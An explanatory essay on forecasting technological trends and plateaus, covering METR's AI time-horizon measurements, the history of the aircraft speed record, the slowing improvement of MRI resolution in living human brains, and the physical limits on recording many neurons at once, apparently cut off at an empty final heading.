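# Technical plateaus in brain imaging and computing, and how to forecast with them

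## What does it mean for a technology to plateau?

A technology plateaus when a measured quantity that had been improving for years, such as the speed of aircraft or the number of neurons a probe can record, stops improving. Plateaus matter in artificial intelligence and neuroscience because many forecasts in both fields rely on trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured quantity will keep changing at its past rate. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, describes the method as fitting a line or curve to historical data, then extending it into the future. The forecast succeeds only if the curve was suitable.

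Most of the argument is about the exponential curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits an exponential to these measurements and rejects a curve that levels off, because METR has seen no evidence of growth slowing down. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology made the opposing case in 2024, arguing that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely and that a trendline gives no sign that it is about to flatten.

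Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) accepts that every exponential ends but argues that this gives sceptics little support, because there is no reason to expect the end to come just when somebody draws the graph. One of its examples is solar power, where official outlooks predicted year after year that new installations would level off, but they kept growing. Another is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and dated the start of the slowdown to June 2025. The next AI model released did not follow that curve, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

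On AI capabilities, the extrapolators have so far been more accurate than the sceptics. But the sceptics' historical cases are real. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s, while the amount of computing a dollar buys kept growing. A claim that computing plateaued and a claim that it didn't can both be true, because they refer to different measures.

### Doubling times and target dates

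A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. A quantity that starts at level L, with a doubling time of T years, reaches L × 2^(t/T) after t years. Setting that expression equal to some target and solving for t gives the date at which the trend arrives there:

years = doubling time × log2(target / present level)

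The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings. A target eight times the present level is three doublings away, and one a thousand times the present level is just under ten.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Suppose a model has a horizon of exactly 16 hours, and the target is a month of human work, or about 167 hours. The target is 10.4 times as long, which is 3.4 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record since 2019, and 130.8 days for models released from 2023 onwards. Reaching the target would take 1.8 years at the first rate and 1.2 years at the second.

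The formula is much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the target. If the doubling time is twice as long, the wait is twice as long. The target matters less because the formula takes its logarithm, so a forecaster who sets it ten times too low will be wrong by only 3.3 doubling times. But when the doubling time is long, this can still be a large error. If a quantity doubles every two years, a thousandfold uncertainty about how much of it a project needs spreads the answer over twenty years.

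Forecasters usually draw such trends on a logarithmic plot, where equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Each doubling raises the curve by the same height and takes the same time, so the exponential becomes a straight line whose steepness depends only on the doubling time. METR's trend is a line of this kind, which Ge and colleagues explain is fitted by regressing the logarithm of the time horizon on the model's release date. A log plot makes extrapolation look easy, since it only requires extending the line with a ruler. It also makes a change of pace easy to see, because the line bends.

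### The airspeed record

The usual alternative to the exponential is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first, then slows towards a ceiling. Its inflection point is where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Astral Codex Ten explains the shape with the example of an epidemic, in which cases multiply while nearly everyone can still be infected, then growth slows as fewer people are left to infect.

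The record for the fastest aircraft looks like several such curves stacked together. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official record in 1906, at 41 km/h. By November 1923 a propeller-driven Curtiss racer had reached 429 km/h, an average of one doubling every five years. Progress then slowed, and the record took more than fifteen years to rise another 76%, to the 755 km/h that a Messerschmitt flew in April 1939. Piston-engined aircraft have barely improved on that since, with a rebuilt P-51 fighter reaching 855 km/h in 2017.

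The reason was the propeller, whose tips move through the air faster than the aircraft does and so reach the speed of sound first. At that speed, drag rises steeply and thrust falls. Plane & Pilot's *General Electric J47 Turbojet Engine* describes how the turbojet, which Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain developed independently, avoided this problem by pushing the aircraft directly with a jet of gas. A British jet raised the speed record to 976 km/h in November 1945. Over the next twenty years, the record doubled about every eleven years, reaching 3,332 km/h.

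Then the second curve flattened too. On 28 July 1976 an SR-71 Blackbird, an American reconnaissance jet, set a speed record of 2,193 miles per hour (3,530 km/h), only 6% faster than the 1965 record. Fifty years later, the 1976 record still stands, according to Air Force Materiel Command.

A forecaster who extended the 1906–1923 trend would have expected aircraft to reach about 3,600 km/h by the spring of 1939, close to the speed the SR-71 reached 37 years later. A sceptic in 1939 who understood the limits of propellers might have concluded that aircraft could not go much faster, and would have been proved wrong within a few years, even though propellers did have those limits. A forecaster who extended the jet trend from 1965 would now expect aircraft to fly at about 160,000 km/h, roughly four times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

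### Hard plateau, slowdown and substitution

People use the word "plateau" for at least three different things, and confusing them leads to bad forecasts. A hard plateau is a lasting stop in a measured trend, caused by a limit that the current method cannot pass. The speed of piston-engined aircraft after 1939 comes close to this. A slowdown is a lasting fall in the growth rate, though not to zero. The overall air speed record slowed in this way after 1923. It had doubled every five years until then, but between 1945 and 1965 it doubled only about every eleven, even with jets. Substitution is progress towards the same goal by another method after the first has stalled, as when the turbojet replaced the propeller.

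The consequences for a target date differ enormously. Take a quantity that doubles every two years and a target a thousand times the present level, and let the trend break after five years:

| What happens after five years | When the quantity reaches the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the trend continues | After 20 years |
| Substitution: growth stops for five years, then another method restores the old rate | After 25 years |
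| Slowdown: the doubling time lengthens from two years to four | After 35 years |
| Hard plateau: growth stops at 5.7 times the present level | Never |

A five-year halt followed by substitution delays progress by only five years, while a slowdown in which progress never stops delays it by fifteen. A lasting slowdown may therefore matter more to the forecast than a temporary halt, even though the halt looks more dramatic on a graph.

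A hard plateau and the pause before a substitution look the same while they are happening. The difference is whether another method exists, and a graph of the old method's performance can't show that. AI may offer a recent example. Ge and colleagues suggest that progress from larger models and more data levelled off, and that training models to reason step by step then took over. They mean this as a warning, since growth would need another breakthrough once reasoning levels off too. Someone extrapolating the trend could reply that, overall, it survived the change of method. On both readings, the exponential is a series of separate advances, and the disagreement is over whether the next one will arrive on time.

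### Physical and economic limits

The reason a trend stops also matters. The propeller reached a physical limit, and no budget would have made it efficient well beyond the speed of sound. The halt after the 1976 speed record is harder to explain. Astral Codex Ten attributes it partly to engines having reached their maximum and partly to a lack of economic or political will to build something better. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* puts the limit of practical flight below Mach 3.2 (3.2 times the speed of sound) and treats the few faster machines as special-purpose craft that the rest of aviation was never going to follow.

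Those machines did exist, however. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane, flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's X-43A, an uncrewed craft with an air-breathing engine, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. Neither counts towards the SR-71's record, which is for crewed jets, and both needed another aircraft to carry them aloft. Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?*, report that the SR-71's airframe could exceed its known top speed, and that NASA may have good reason to try this with new engines. NASA already has a programme to return one of the aircraft to flight (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *Former SR-71 Engineer Talks NASA's Blackbird Revival Program*). This suggests that the limit was largely economic. Air friction heats a fast aircraft severely, which made each extra kilometre per hour more expensive, and at some point nobody wanted to pay for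 more speed.

Airlines stopped pursuing higher speeds much earlier and for simpler reasons. AI as Normal Technology argues that the market came to value fuel efficiency over speed. It rejects the common explanation that regulation was to blame, because the fastest aircraft are military and the 1973 US rule that in effect banned civil supersonic flight over land never applied to them. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, and no airliner flies that fast now.

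Physical and economic limits pose different problems for a forecaster. An engineer can often calculate a physical limit in advance, and it stays fixed until somebody changes the method. An economic limit depends on what buyers want, so it can move in either direction, and it can arrive without the curve gradually bending first. According to the newsletter, this happened to clock speeds when chip makers judged further increases too costly and mostly pointless and stopped competing on them. Heat contributed substantially to the cost, so the limit was partly physical, but nobody could have predicted the date of that decision from the curve.

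### Choosing the measure

Clock speed is a property of a component, but forecasting AI or brain simulation requires knowing how much computing a project can afford. Price-performance measures this as the number of computing operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. A chip that runs at the same clock speed as its predecessor but performs many more operations in parallel improves price-performance while clock speed stays flat. *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI* calls the choice of metrics, and how they relate to the actual dynamics, a very basic issue, and much of the disagreement over plateaus stems from it.

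Some measures also flatten because they reach the limit of what they can measure. A test score cannot pass 100%, so it must level off as models improve, whatever happens to the underlying ability. METR devised time horizons to avoid that ceiling, but a finite set of tasks also has a limit, as METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours shows.

Whole brain emulation is especially exposed to these mistakes because it depends on several measures at once. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, while an ordinary simulation only has to match the outward results. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed scanning a brain's structure and building the model from the scan. They thought that extrapolations of then-current technology might be enough to achieve this.

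*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists three capabilities that brain emulation requires: recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the resulting model in a real or simulated body. The first two depend on neurotechnology and the third largely on computing. Since an emulation needs all three, a forecaster has to estimate when each will be ready and use the latest date. A hard plateau in recording would hold up emulation however cheap computers became, unless another method could supply the same information. A forecast for the third capability also has to track more than operations per dollar, because Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware bottlenecks for models on the scale of a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the speed at which chips exchange data.

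## Has the resolution of imaging in living human brains stalled?

Recording a brain's activity would be much easier if a scanner could do it from outside the skull. Around 2000 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that scanners were well on their way to this. In September 2000 he wrote in *Business 2.0* that the resolution of brain scanning, per unit volume, was doubling every 12 months. A few months later, Fehlinger (2001) quoted the passage in a mailing-list post, *Re: trends in brain imaging*, and said he had not seen a more detailed analysis supporting it.

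Kurzweil repeated the figure in June 2003, when he told a radiology conference in Boston that resolution had essentially been doubling every year, according to *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence* (Ridley, 2003). He also called reverse-engineering the brain within 25 years a conservative projection. His 2005 book gave the same doubling time, beside a logarithmic chart of scanner resolution in millimetres.

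The book's website lists three sources for the chart under the heading *Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning*: a 1990 economic study of CT scanners, the president of a company called Neuromed, and a 2000 paper on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the human head. This is thin support for an exponential law, because the chart joins two technologies and rests on a single MRI paper. CT scanners use X-rays, while MRI scanners use magnets and radio waves. The MRI paper's title mentions "2K x 2K" images, or about 2,000 pixels each way. Across a head 20 cm wide, each pixel would be about 0.1 mm wide, which is smaller than the pixels in the best scans of living people since then, described below.

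Members of the mailing list objected at the time. One who signed as mez (2001) thought Kurzweil's arithmetic was sloppy and wrote to ask him for the data. In the same thread, Leitl (2001) put the best MRI of a human head at about 0.25 mm within each slice. He argued that an improvement from about 1 cm to that resolution over a few decades didn't justify a straight line on a log plot.

Leitl was too dismissive of past progress. The first MRI dates from 1973. If its voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) were 1 cm cubes, and the best in 2001 measured 0.25 × 0.25 × 1 mm, their volume shrank 16,000-fold in 28 years, halving every two years on average. Two endpoints cannot show that the progress was steady, but it was fast. His argument about the future has held up better. He wrote that strong, uniform magnets are hard to scale up and that the radio energy a scanner deposits will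 eventually harm the patient.

### Testing the claim

Doubling the resolution per unit volume means halving the volume of a voxel. An ordinary structural scan in 2000 had voxels of about 1 mm³. After 26 annual halvings, they would be 67 million times smaller, or about 2.5 µm on a side. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) gives the density of neurons in mouse cortex as roughly one per cube 22 µm on a side. At that density, the trend would have reached one voxel per neuron in 2016 and about 700 voxels per neuron by 2026.

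Real scans fall far short of this. *Multiscale characterization of the human claustrum from histology to MRI* (2026) reports that 1 mm is still the most typical resolution for structural scans, and puts the practical limit at 0.5 mm for a whole-brain scan of 15 minutes or less. Longer scans have produced finer images. The scan described in *T1-weighted in vivo human whole brain MRI dataset* has a resolution of 0.25 mm and took eight hours of scanning one person. *Highest Resolution In Vivo Human Brain MRI Using Prospective Motion Correction* (2015) reached 0.2 mm, but only for blood vessels in a slab 2.8 cm thick.

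The strongest MRI scanner used on people so far is Iseult, a French machine with a field of 11.7 tesla (T), compared with 1.5 or 3 T for hospital scanners. *In vivo imaging of the human brain with the Iseult 11.7-T MRI* (Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues, 2024) presented Iseult's first images of living brains, with voxels of 0.19 × 0.19 × 1 mm from a scan of about five minutes.

Functional MRI (fMRI), which follows brain activity over time, has coarser voxels because it must take a new picture every second or two. In 2000 they were typically 1 to 3 mm on a side. *Functional MRI of the Human Hippocampus at 10.5T* (2026) reached 0.5 mm in a small region deep in the brain, with 50 minutes of functional scanning for each of four participants. *Human fMRI at 11.7T* (Obriot, Amor and colleagues, 2026) covered the whole brain with 1.2 mm voxels, taking a picture every 2.1 seconds.

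| Scan of a living human brain | Voxel in 2000 | Voxel reached by 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, whole brain, up to 15 minutes | 1 mm cube | 0.5 mm cube | 8.7 years |
| Structural, slices at 11.7 T, 5 minutes | 1 mm cube | 0.19 × 0.19 × 1 mm | 5.4 years |
| Structural, whole brain, 8 hours | 1 mm cube | 0.25 mm cube | 4.3 years |
| Structural, vessels in a 2.8 cm slab | 1 mm cube | 0.2 mm cube | 3.7 years |
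| Functional, hippocampus, 50 minutes | 1 mm cube | 0.5 mm cube | 8.7 years |
| Functional, whole brain every 2 seconds | 3 mm cube | 1.2 mm cube | 6.6 years |

The actual doubling time was therefore about four to nine years, compared with Kurzweil's one year. Even the eight-hour scan has voxels a million times larger than his trend implies.

These figures also overstate the scanners' progress, because most of the table compares the best results of recent years with ordinary ones from 2000. Leitl put the best pixels in 2001 at 0.25 mm, at 3 T. Iseult's are 0.19 mm, about a quarter narrower after 23 years. Functional imaging has a similar history. In 2005, researchers with a 2.9 T scanner detected activity in the visual cortex with voxels of 0.3 × 0.3 × 1.5 mm, or 0.135 mm³. The hippocampus voxels of 2026 are 0.125 mm³. The newer result is still a considerable advance, because the hippocampus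 is farther from the skull than the visual cortex, so a receiver picks up a weaker signal from it.

MRI has come close to the improvement Kurzweil predicted, though not in living people. Duke Today's *Brain Images Just Got 64 Million Times Sharper* (2023) describes a mouse brain imaged with 5 µm voxels, 64 million times smaller than those of a clinical scan. *New MRI Brain Scans Provide Unprecedented Detail* (Goldsmith, 2020) reports a resolution of 0.1 mm for a donated human brain.

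### Why smaller voxels need so much time

An MRI scanner's main magnet weakly aligns hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water. A radio pulse tips these nuclei over, and as they rotate they give off a faint radio signal that coils around the head pick up. Additional magnetic fields, called gradients, make the signal's frequency depend on position, so a computer can work out how much signal came from each voxel.

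A smaller voxel contains less water and gives less signal. Most of the noise comes from the rest of the head and from the electronics, so it doesn't shrink with the voxel. Halving the voxel's edge divides its volume by eight, and the signal with it. Researchers can repeat the scan and average the results, but averaging reduces noise only by the square root of the number of repeats. Making up for an eightfold loss of signal therefore takes 64 repeats. In general, with the same equipment and the same picture quality:

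scan time ∝ 1 / (voxel edge)^6

Halving the voxel edge lengthens a ten-minute scan to nearly 11 hours. The formula gives a scan time of 39 billion years for a voxel edge of 2.5 µm, starting from a five-minute scan at 1 mm.

In practice, researchers accept noisier images and build better receivers, which is why the 0.25 mm scan took eight hours rather than two weeks. But nobody can hold their head still to within a fraction of a millimetre for hours, and breathing and the pulse move the brain even when the head is still. Motion spoiled about two-thirds of Boulant and colleagues' high-resolution scans, even though they lasted only minutes.

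### What stronger magnets add

A stronger magnet aligns more nuclei, and the signal-to-noise ratio grows somewhat faster than the field. To measure the gain in resolution, Boulant and colleagues scanned people for 4 minutes 17 seconds at each of three field strengths, with settings that kept the contrast-to-noise ratio similar. The pixels were 0.5 mm wide at 3 T, 0.325 mm at 7 T and 0.2 mm at 11.7 T, always in slices 1 mm thick. A field 3.9 times as strong allowed voxels 6.25 times smaller in volume. *World premiere living brain imaged with unrivaled clarity*, from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), estimates that a hospital scanner would need hours to match the picture from Iseult, the 11.7 T machine CEA built. So far, the stronger magnets have mostly saved time, and the 0.2 mm scan of 2015 still has smaller voxels than any of the 10.5 T and 11.7 T images described here.

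Magnets also improve slowly. The paper behind Kurzweil's chart used an 8 T magnet in 2000, and the first living person entered an 11.7 T field in 2023. At that pace, field strength doubles about every 42 years. Iseult, the 11.7 T scanner project, began in 2001 and took nearly two decades of research and development. Its magnet weighs 132 tonnes and contains 182 km of superconducting wire, and 7,000 litres of liquid helium keep the wire at 1.8 K.

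Several side effects offset part of the gain. The radio waves that tip the nuclei get shorter as the field rises, and at 11.7 T their wavelength is short compared with the brain. *Ultra-high field for fast imaging of the human brain at mesoscale resolution* explains that the waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, so parts of the image are falsely bright or dark. Boulant and colleagues largely corrected this with several transmitters, each sending a tailored pulse.

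The radio waves also heat the head, more so at higher fields, and safety rules cap their power. The cap matters most for diffusion MRI, which needs strong pulses and traces nerve fibres by the movement of water along them. *A Numerical Alternative to MR Thermometry for Safety Validation* (2026) reports the first diffusion scans at 10.5 T, with voxels of 1.05 mm. At 7 T, where heating is less of a constraint and the methods are more mature, *Submillimeter diffusion MRI using an in-plane segmented 3D multi-slab acquisition* reports voxels of 0.53 to 0.65 mm.

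Finer voxels also require stronger gradients that switch on and off faster. Rapid switching induces electric currents in the body, and above some rate these currents make nerves fire and muscles twitch. A better magnet can't raise that limit, because it comes from human physiology. The static field has been less of a problem. Boulant and colleagues put 20 volunteers in the scanner at full field and another 20 with the magnet secretly off, and found no significant differences between the groups in tests of balance, attention and blood pressure.

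### The movement of water

Even unlimited scan time would not give MRI the resolution of a microscope. Marblestone and colleagues worked out the physical limits of each way of recording from a mouse brain, and conclude that the diffusion and relaxation of water constrain magnetic resonance.

Relaxation is the fading of the signal after each radio pulse. In grey matter, the fMRI signal fades with a time constant of about 28 milliseconds at 7 T and 19 milliseconds at 11.7 T, according to the values Obriot and colleagues adopted. A stronger magnet gives more signal but leaves less time to measure it.

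The water also moves during that time. In time t, a molecule typically diffuses a distance of √(2Dt) along one direction, where D, the diffusion coefficient, is about 1 µm² per millisecond in brain tissue. In 19 milliseconds it travels about 6 µm, so much of the water in a 2.5 µm voxel would leave before the scanner finished measuring it. Shorter measurements reduce this blurring, but they collect less signal and need stronger gradients.

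### Blood flow as a stand-in for neurons

Functional MRI also has a problem that smaller voxels cannot solve. It detects changes in blood oxygen, not the electrical activity of neurons. When neurons in a region become more active, nearby vessels deliver extra oxygenated blood. Haemoglobin without oxygen slightly disturbs the magnetic field, so the change in oxygen alters the MRI signal, usually by a few percent.

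The blood response is slow and blurred. A neuron's electrical impulse, or spike, lasts about 2 milliseconds, but the blood response peaks several seconds later. A single small vessel also supplies many neurons, so its response reflects their combined activity. Marblestone and colleagues state that blood-oxygen signals cannot reach single-neuron resolution.

Stronger magnets make the blood signal easier to detect, but Obriot and colleagues' first attempts at 11.7 T, on two volunteers, failed to find the default mode network, a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together when a person rests. One likely cause was vibration from the switching gradients, which disturbed the magnetic field. Obriot and colleagues reshaped the gradient pulses to avoid a mechanical resonance near 1,350 Hz and added a system that tracked head movements. They then found the network in four new volunteers.

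They also found that physiological noise, which comes from breathing, heartbeat and spontaneous brain activity, had become the main source of noise in their measurements. This noise grows in proportion to the signal, so when it dominates, a stronger magnet raises both together and does little to improve the signal-to-noise ratio at that voxel size. With smaller voxels, electronic noise matters more and a stronger magnet helps again, so the result supports using high fields to shrink voxels.

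The other non-invasive methods don't get around these limits. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records magnetic fields outside the head. Both track activity millisecond by millisecond, but each sensor picks up the sum of a great many neurons, and many different patterns of brain activity could produce the same readings. MEG locates activity to within about a centimetre. Functional ultrasound, like fMRI, measures blood, and the adult skull absorbs and distorts the sound. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that fMRI and EEG do not provide the detail that brain emulation needs, and cover them only briefly for that reason.

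### A slowdown, short of the target

The resolution of imaging in living human brains is still improving, but more slowly than it once did. Voxel volume halved about every two years up to 2001, on Leitl's rough figures, and has taken four to nine years to halve since. Progress at the finest resolutions looks close to a standstill, though scans that once took hours now take minutes and reach deeper into the brain.

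There is a good case that resolution will improve further, and little of it depends on stronger magnets. Feinberg, Beckett and colleagues (2023), in *Next-generation MRI scanner designed for ultra-high-resolution human brain imaging*, redesigned a scanner at 7 T, a field strength that laboratories already use. It shows functional features 0.4 mm across, compared with 2 or 3 mm on a standard 3 T machine. Sanders, writing for the University of California, puts the improvement over existing 7 T scanners at up to tenfold. At 10.5 T, *Mesoscopic whole-brain T2\*-weighted and associated quantitative MRI in healthy humans* used receivers with 80 and 128 channels, which let the scanner skip more than 90% of the usual measurements and still produce a good image. *Advancing whole‐brain BOLD functional MRI in humans at 10.5 T* (2025) combined such receivers with motion correction to improve functional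 scans of the whole brain. Boulant and colleagues think their images have enough signal to allow even finer resolution.

A 14 T scanner is also under development. If voxels keep shrinking with field strength as they did between 3 and 11.7 T, the new scanner will make them about a fifth smaller. Better receivers and motion correction might shrink them far more.

These gains would be valuable to neuroscience, since the layers of the cortex are fractions of a millimetre thick, but they would not make single neurons visible. The totals given by Marblestone and colleagues imply that the human brain has about 67,000 neurons per cubic millimetre on average, so a 0.5 mm voxel contains about 8,000. A voxel with a tenth of that volume would still contain about 800. At the doubling times since 2000, voxels would shrink to the size of one neuron between about 2060 and 2140. Even then, fMRI would still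 measure the blood vessels around the neuron, so it faces a hard plateau for recording individual neurons.

Kurzweil's answer to this was to substitute another technology. In his 2005 book, he predicted that during the 2020s billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and scan each neuron from close by, but no such robots exist. A more modest possibility is a contrast agent, a substance that would enter the brain and change the MRI signal directly when neurons fire. Marblestone and colleagues think MRI would need such an agent to record single neurons. The signal would no longer depend on blood, but the water would still diffuse. Current methods of recording individual neurons in living brains put electrodes inside the skull or shine light into exposed tissue, and so far they reach only a small fraction of a human brain.

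## What limits the number of neurons that can be recorded at once?

Electrodes can detect the spikes of single neurons, and researchers have been adding more electrodes since the 1950s. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from five decades and noted how many neurons each had recorded simultaneously. The largest numbers from each era grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 7.4 years. If that continued, they wrote, physiologists would be recording about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. Musacchio's *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* finds that this has largely come true, since recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine.

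The forecast was, if anything, too cautious. In 2013, Marblestone and colleagues put the number of neurons that electrode arrays could record at once at about 250. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues put the upper end at a few thousand. The number doubled every 3.6 years if "a few thousand" means 2,500, or every 2.8 years if it means 5,000.

### Refitting the trend

Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist, had already argued in 2021 that a doubling time of seven years was too long. On his blog, xcorr, he applied Poisson regression to a newer collection of electrode recordings and got 4.5 years. A second model, in which the doubling time shrinks, fitted better and gave a current value of 3.6 years. He estimated a little under two years for optical imaging, but warned that more data could change the numbers a lot.

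Part of the disagreement is statistical. The usual method is log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the counts, as METR does with time horizons. An error of a factor of two then carries the same weight whether the study recorded 4 neurons or 1,000.

Poisson regression fits an exponential to the counts themselves and assumes that each count varies around the curve with a variance equal to its expected value. The standard deviation is therefore 2 for an expected count of 4, or 50%, but about 32 for an expected count of 1,000, or 3%. Under this assumption, a miss by a factor of two is unremarkable for an early study with few neurons and almost impossible for a recent study with many, so the curve follows the large recent recordings closely.

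If growth had been steady, the two methods would roughly agree. But if the number of neurons doubled every eight years for thirty years and then every four years for another thirty, with studies spread evenly over time, log-linear regression would give a doubling time of 5.3 years and Poisson regression would give 4.1. The log-linear estimate is close to an average over the whole period, while the Poisson estimate is close to the recent pace, which is usually what a forecaster wants.

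But laboratories differ from one another by far more than 3%, so a few exceptional recordings can shift the whole curve in a Poisson regression. Mineault ran into this problem with the imaging data and switched to a model that allows more scatter. His range of 3.5 to 3.7 years for the current electrode doubling time is probably too narrow for the same reason.

Stevenson redid the analysis with slightly different models and got doubling times of 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. His lab's website, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven years. The site covers only electrical recording and starts around 1950, when recording with several electrodes began. Its average over many decades is compatible with a faster recent pace.

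The line also doesn't show that the recording devices changed several times. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (2015) attributes the growth largely to better electrodes. Tetrodes, which have four recording sites a few hundredths of a millimetre apart, were followed by polytrodes with 8 to 64 channels. The software that interprets the signals improved more slowly.

### Extending the trend to a whole mouse brain

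A mouse brain has about 75 million neurons. The formula for target dates gives very different answers for electrodes and for calcium imaging, an optical method that detects the calcium entering active neurons:

| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Doublings to 75 million | Doubling time | Years to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, long-run trend | 5,000 | 13.9 | 7 years | 97 |
| Electrodes, Mineault's refit | 5,000 | 13.9 | 4.5 years | 62 |
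| Calcium imaging | 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 2 years | 12 |

The starting number for electrodes matters little. Sumner Norman, who made a similar extrapolation in an online discussion, started from 10,000 neurons, which he called optimistic, but that removes only one doubling. Using light instead of electrodes matters much more, because it moves the date from late this century, or even the next, to the late 2030s.

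Mineault credited the fast optical trend to the phone and telecommunications industries, which had made good light sensors very cheap. But cheap sensors don't reduce the scattering of light in brain tissue, which he acknowledged was still an unsolved problem.

### Three budgets

Marblestone and colleagues used physics to estimate what it would take to sample every neuron in a mouse brain 1,000 times a second, fast enough to catch individual spikes, without harming the animal. They set out three budgets, which they describe as first approximations.

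The first is for data. Recording one bit per neuron per millisecond, for "spike" or "no spike", produces 7.5 × 10^10 bits a second. Recording the full shape of each neuron's signal would produce about 100 times as much. Compression could reduce the spike data, since a neuron that fires five times a second is silent most of the time and produces only about 45 bits of information a second, compared with 1,000 uncompressed.

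The second limit is heat. Brain tissue can be 2 °C warmer than normal for hours without severe damage. At that temperature, blood flow removes about 40 mW from a mouse's half-gram brain, so Marblestone and colleagues set that as the most power a recording device should add. The brain itself uses about 15 mW. The brain takes two or three minutes to warm up, so a short experiment could exceed 40 mW.

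The third limit is on space. Marblestone and colleagues assumed that equipment should displace no more than 1% of the brain's volume, or about 4 mm³ in a mouse. They call this a first guess, because nobody had established how much displacement a brain can tolerate. In one earlier experiment, surgeons implanted 704 electrodes in a macaque's cortex, but these displaced less than 0.01% of the brain.

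### What the budgets mean for electrodes

An electrode detects a spike as a small change in voltage. The signal falls by a factor of about 2.7 with every 28 µm of distance from the neuron. If a spike right next to the electrode is 100 times as strong as the noise, the signal drops to the level of the noise at a distance of

28 µm × ln(100) ≈ 130 µm

Reducing the noise tenfold extends an electrode's recording range only to about 190 µm. With a range of 130 µm, about 130,000 electrodes would put every neuron in a mouse brain within reach of at least one.

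But each electrode would then pick up about 800 neurons, and software would have to work out which of them produced each spike, a task called spike sorting. Marblestone and colleagues estimated how much information one electrode can carry, using Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel:

capacity = bandwidth × log2(1 + signal power / noise power)

For the 400 more distant neurons, the capacity is about 40,000 bits a second. Reporting their spikes to the nearest millisecond takes 400,000 bits a second without compression, and about 20,000 with the best possible compression. Sorting all 800 neurons is therefore barely possible even in theory. Marblestone and colleagues put a realistic limit at around 100 neurons per electrode, so covering the brain would take 750,000 electrodes. The software available in 2013 could separate about 10 neurons per electrode at best, which would raise the number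 of electrodes to 7.5 million.

The wires for 7.5 million electrodes could fit within 1% of the brain's volume if they were about 0.4 µm thick. Each would need to be about 4 mm long to reach the surface. Chip-making methods can produce structures that small, but inserting millions of wires without cutting the blood supply would be harder.

Heat becomes a problem only if the amplifiers go inside the skull, where amplifying 7.5 million channels would take at least 500 mW, more than 12 times the heat budget. Tiny radio transmitters scattered through the brain could not carry whole-brain data without using excessive power, because radio has too little bandwidth. Infrared light or ultrasound might do better.

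### What the budgets mean for light

For optical recording, researchers usually genetically modify neurons to produce an indicator, a fluorescent protein whose brightness changes with the neuron's activity. A microscope then images many neurons at once without touching them.

Brain tissue scatters light. A photon of visible or near-infrared light travels an average of roughly 25 to 200 µm before something deflects it, a distance called the scattering length. The fraction of photons that travel a distance d without being deflected is e^(−d/L), where L is the scattering length. At a depth of 1 mm, that is one photon in 150 if L is 200 µm, and one in 22,000 if L is 100 µm. Deflected photons may still reach the detector, but they can no longer be traced to the neuron they came from. Ordinary microscopes using visible light can therefore separate neurons only down to a few hundred micrometres,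 and a mouse brain is several millimetres deep.

Two-photon microscopy can image deeper, to more than 1 mm. It scans the tissue with pulses of infrared light, which scatters less. An indicator molecule glows only when two photons hit it at almost the same time, which happens at the focus of the beam and hardly anywhere else. Almost all the light that comes back is therefore from that point, however often it scattered on the way out.

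It also produces a lot of heat. Each neuron needs at least one pulse of about 0.1 nanojoules every time the microscope samples it. Rounding the mouse brain up to 100 million neurons, Marblestone and colleagues got

10^8 neurons × 1,000 samples a second × 0.1 nJ = 10 W

This is 250 times the heat budget. Much brighter indicators, such as tiny semiconductor crystals called quantum dots, might reduce the power to about 100 mW. Scanning with a single beam would also be too slow. If the beam moved to a new neuron every 0.1 microseconds, it would take 10 seconds to visit them all, which is 10,000 times too long.

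The same calculation shows how calcium imaging can cover so many neurons. At two samples a second, the minimum power falls from 10 W to 20 mW, which is within the budget, so heat alone does not rule out slow imaging of a whole mouse brain. Heat becomes prohibitive when the microscope has to sample fast enough to detect spikes.

### Recording inside the cell

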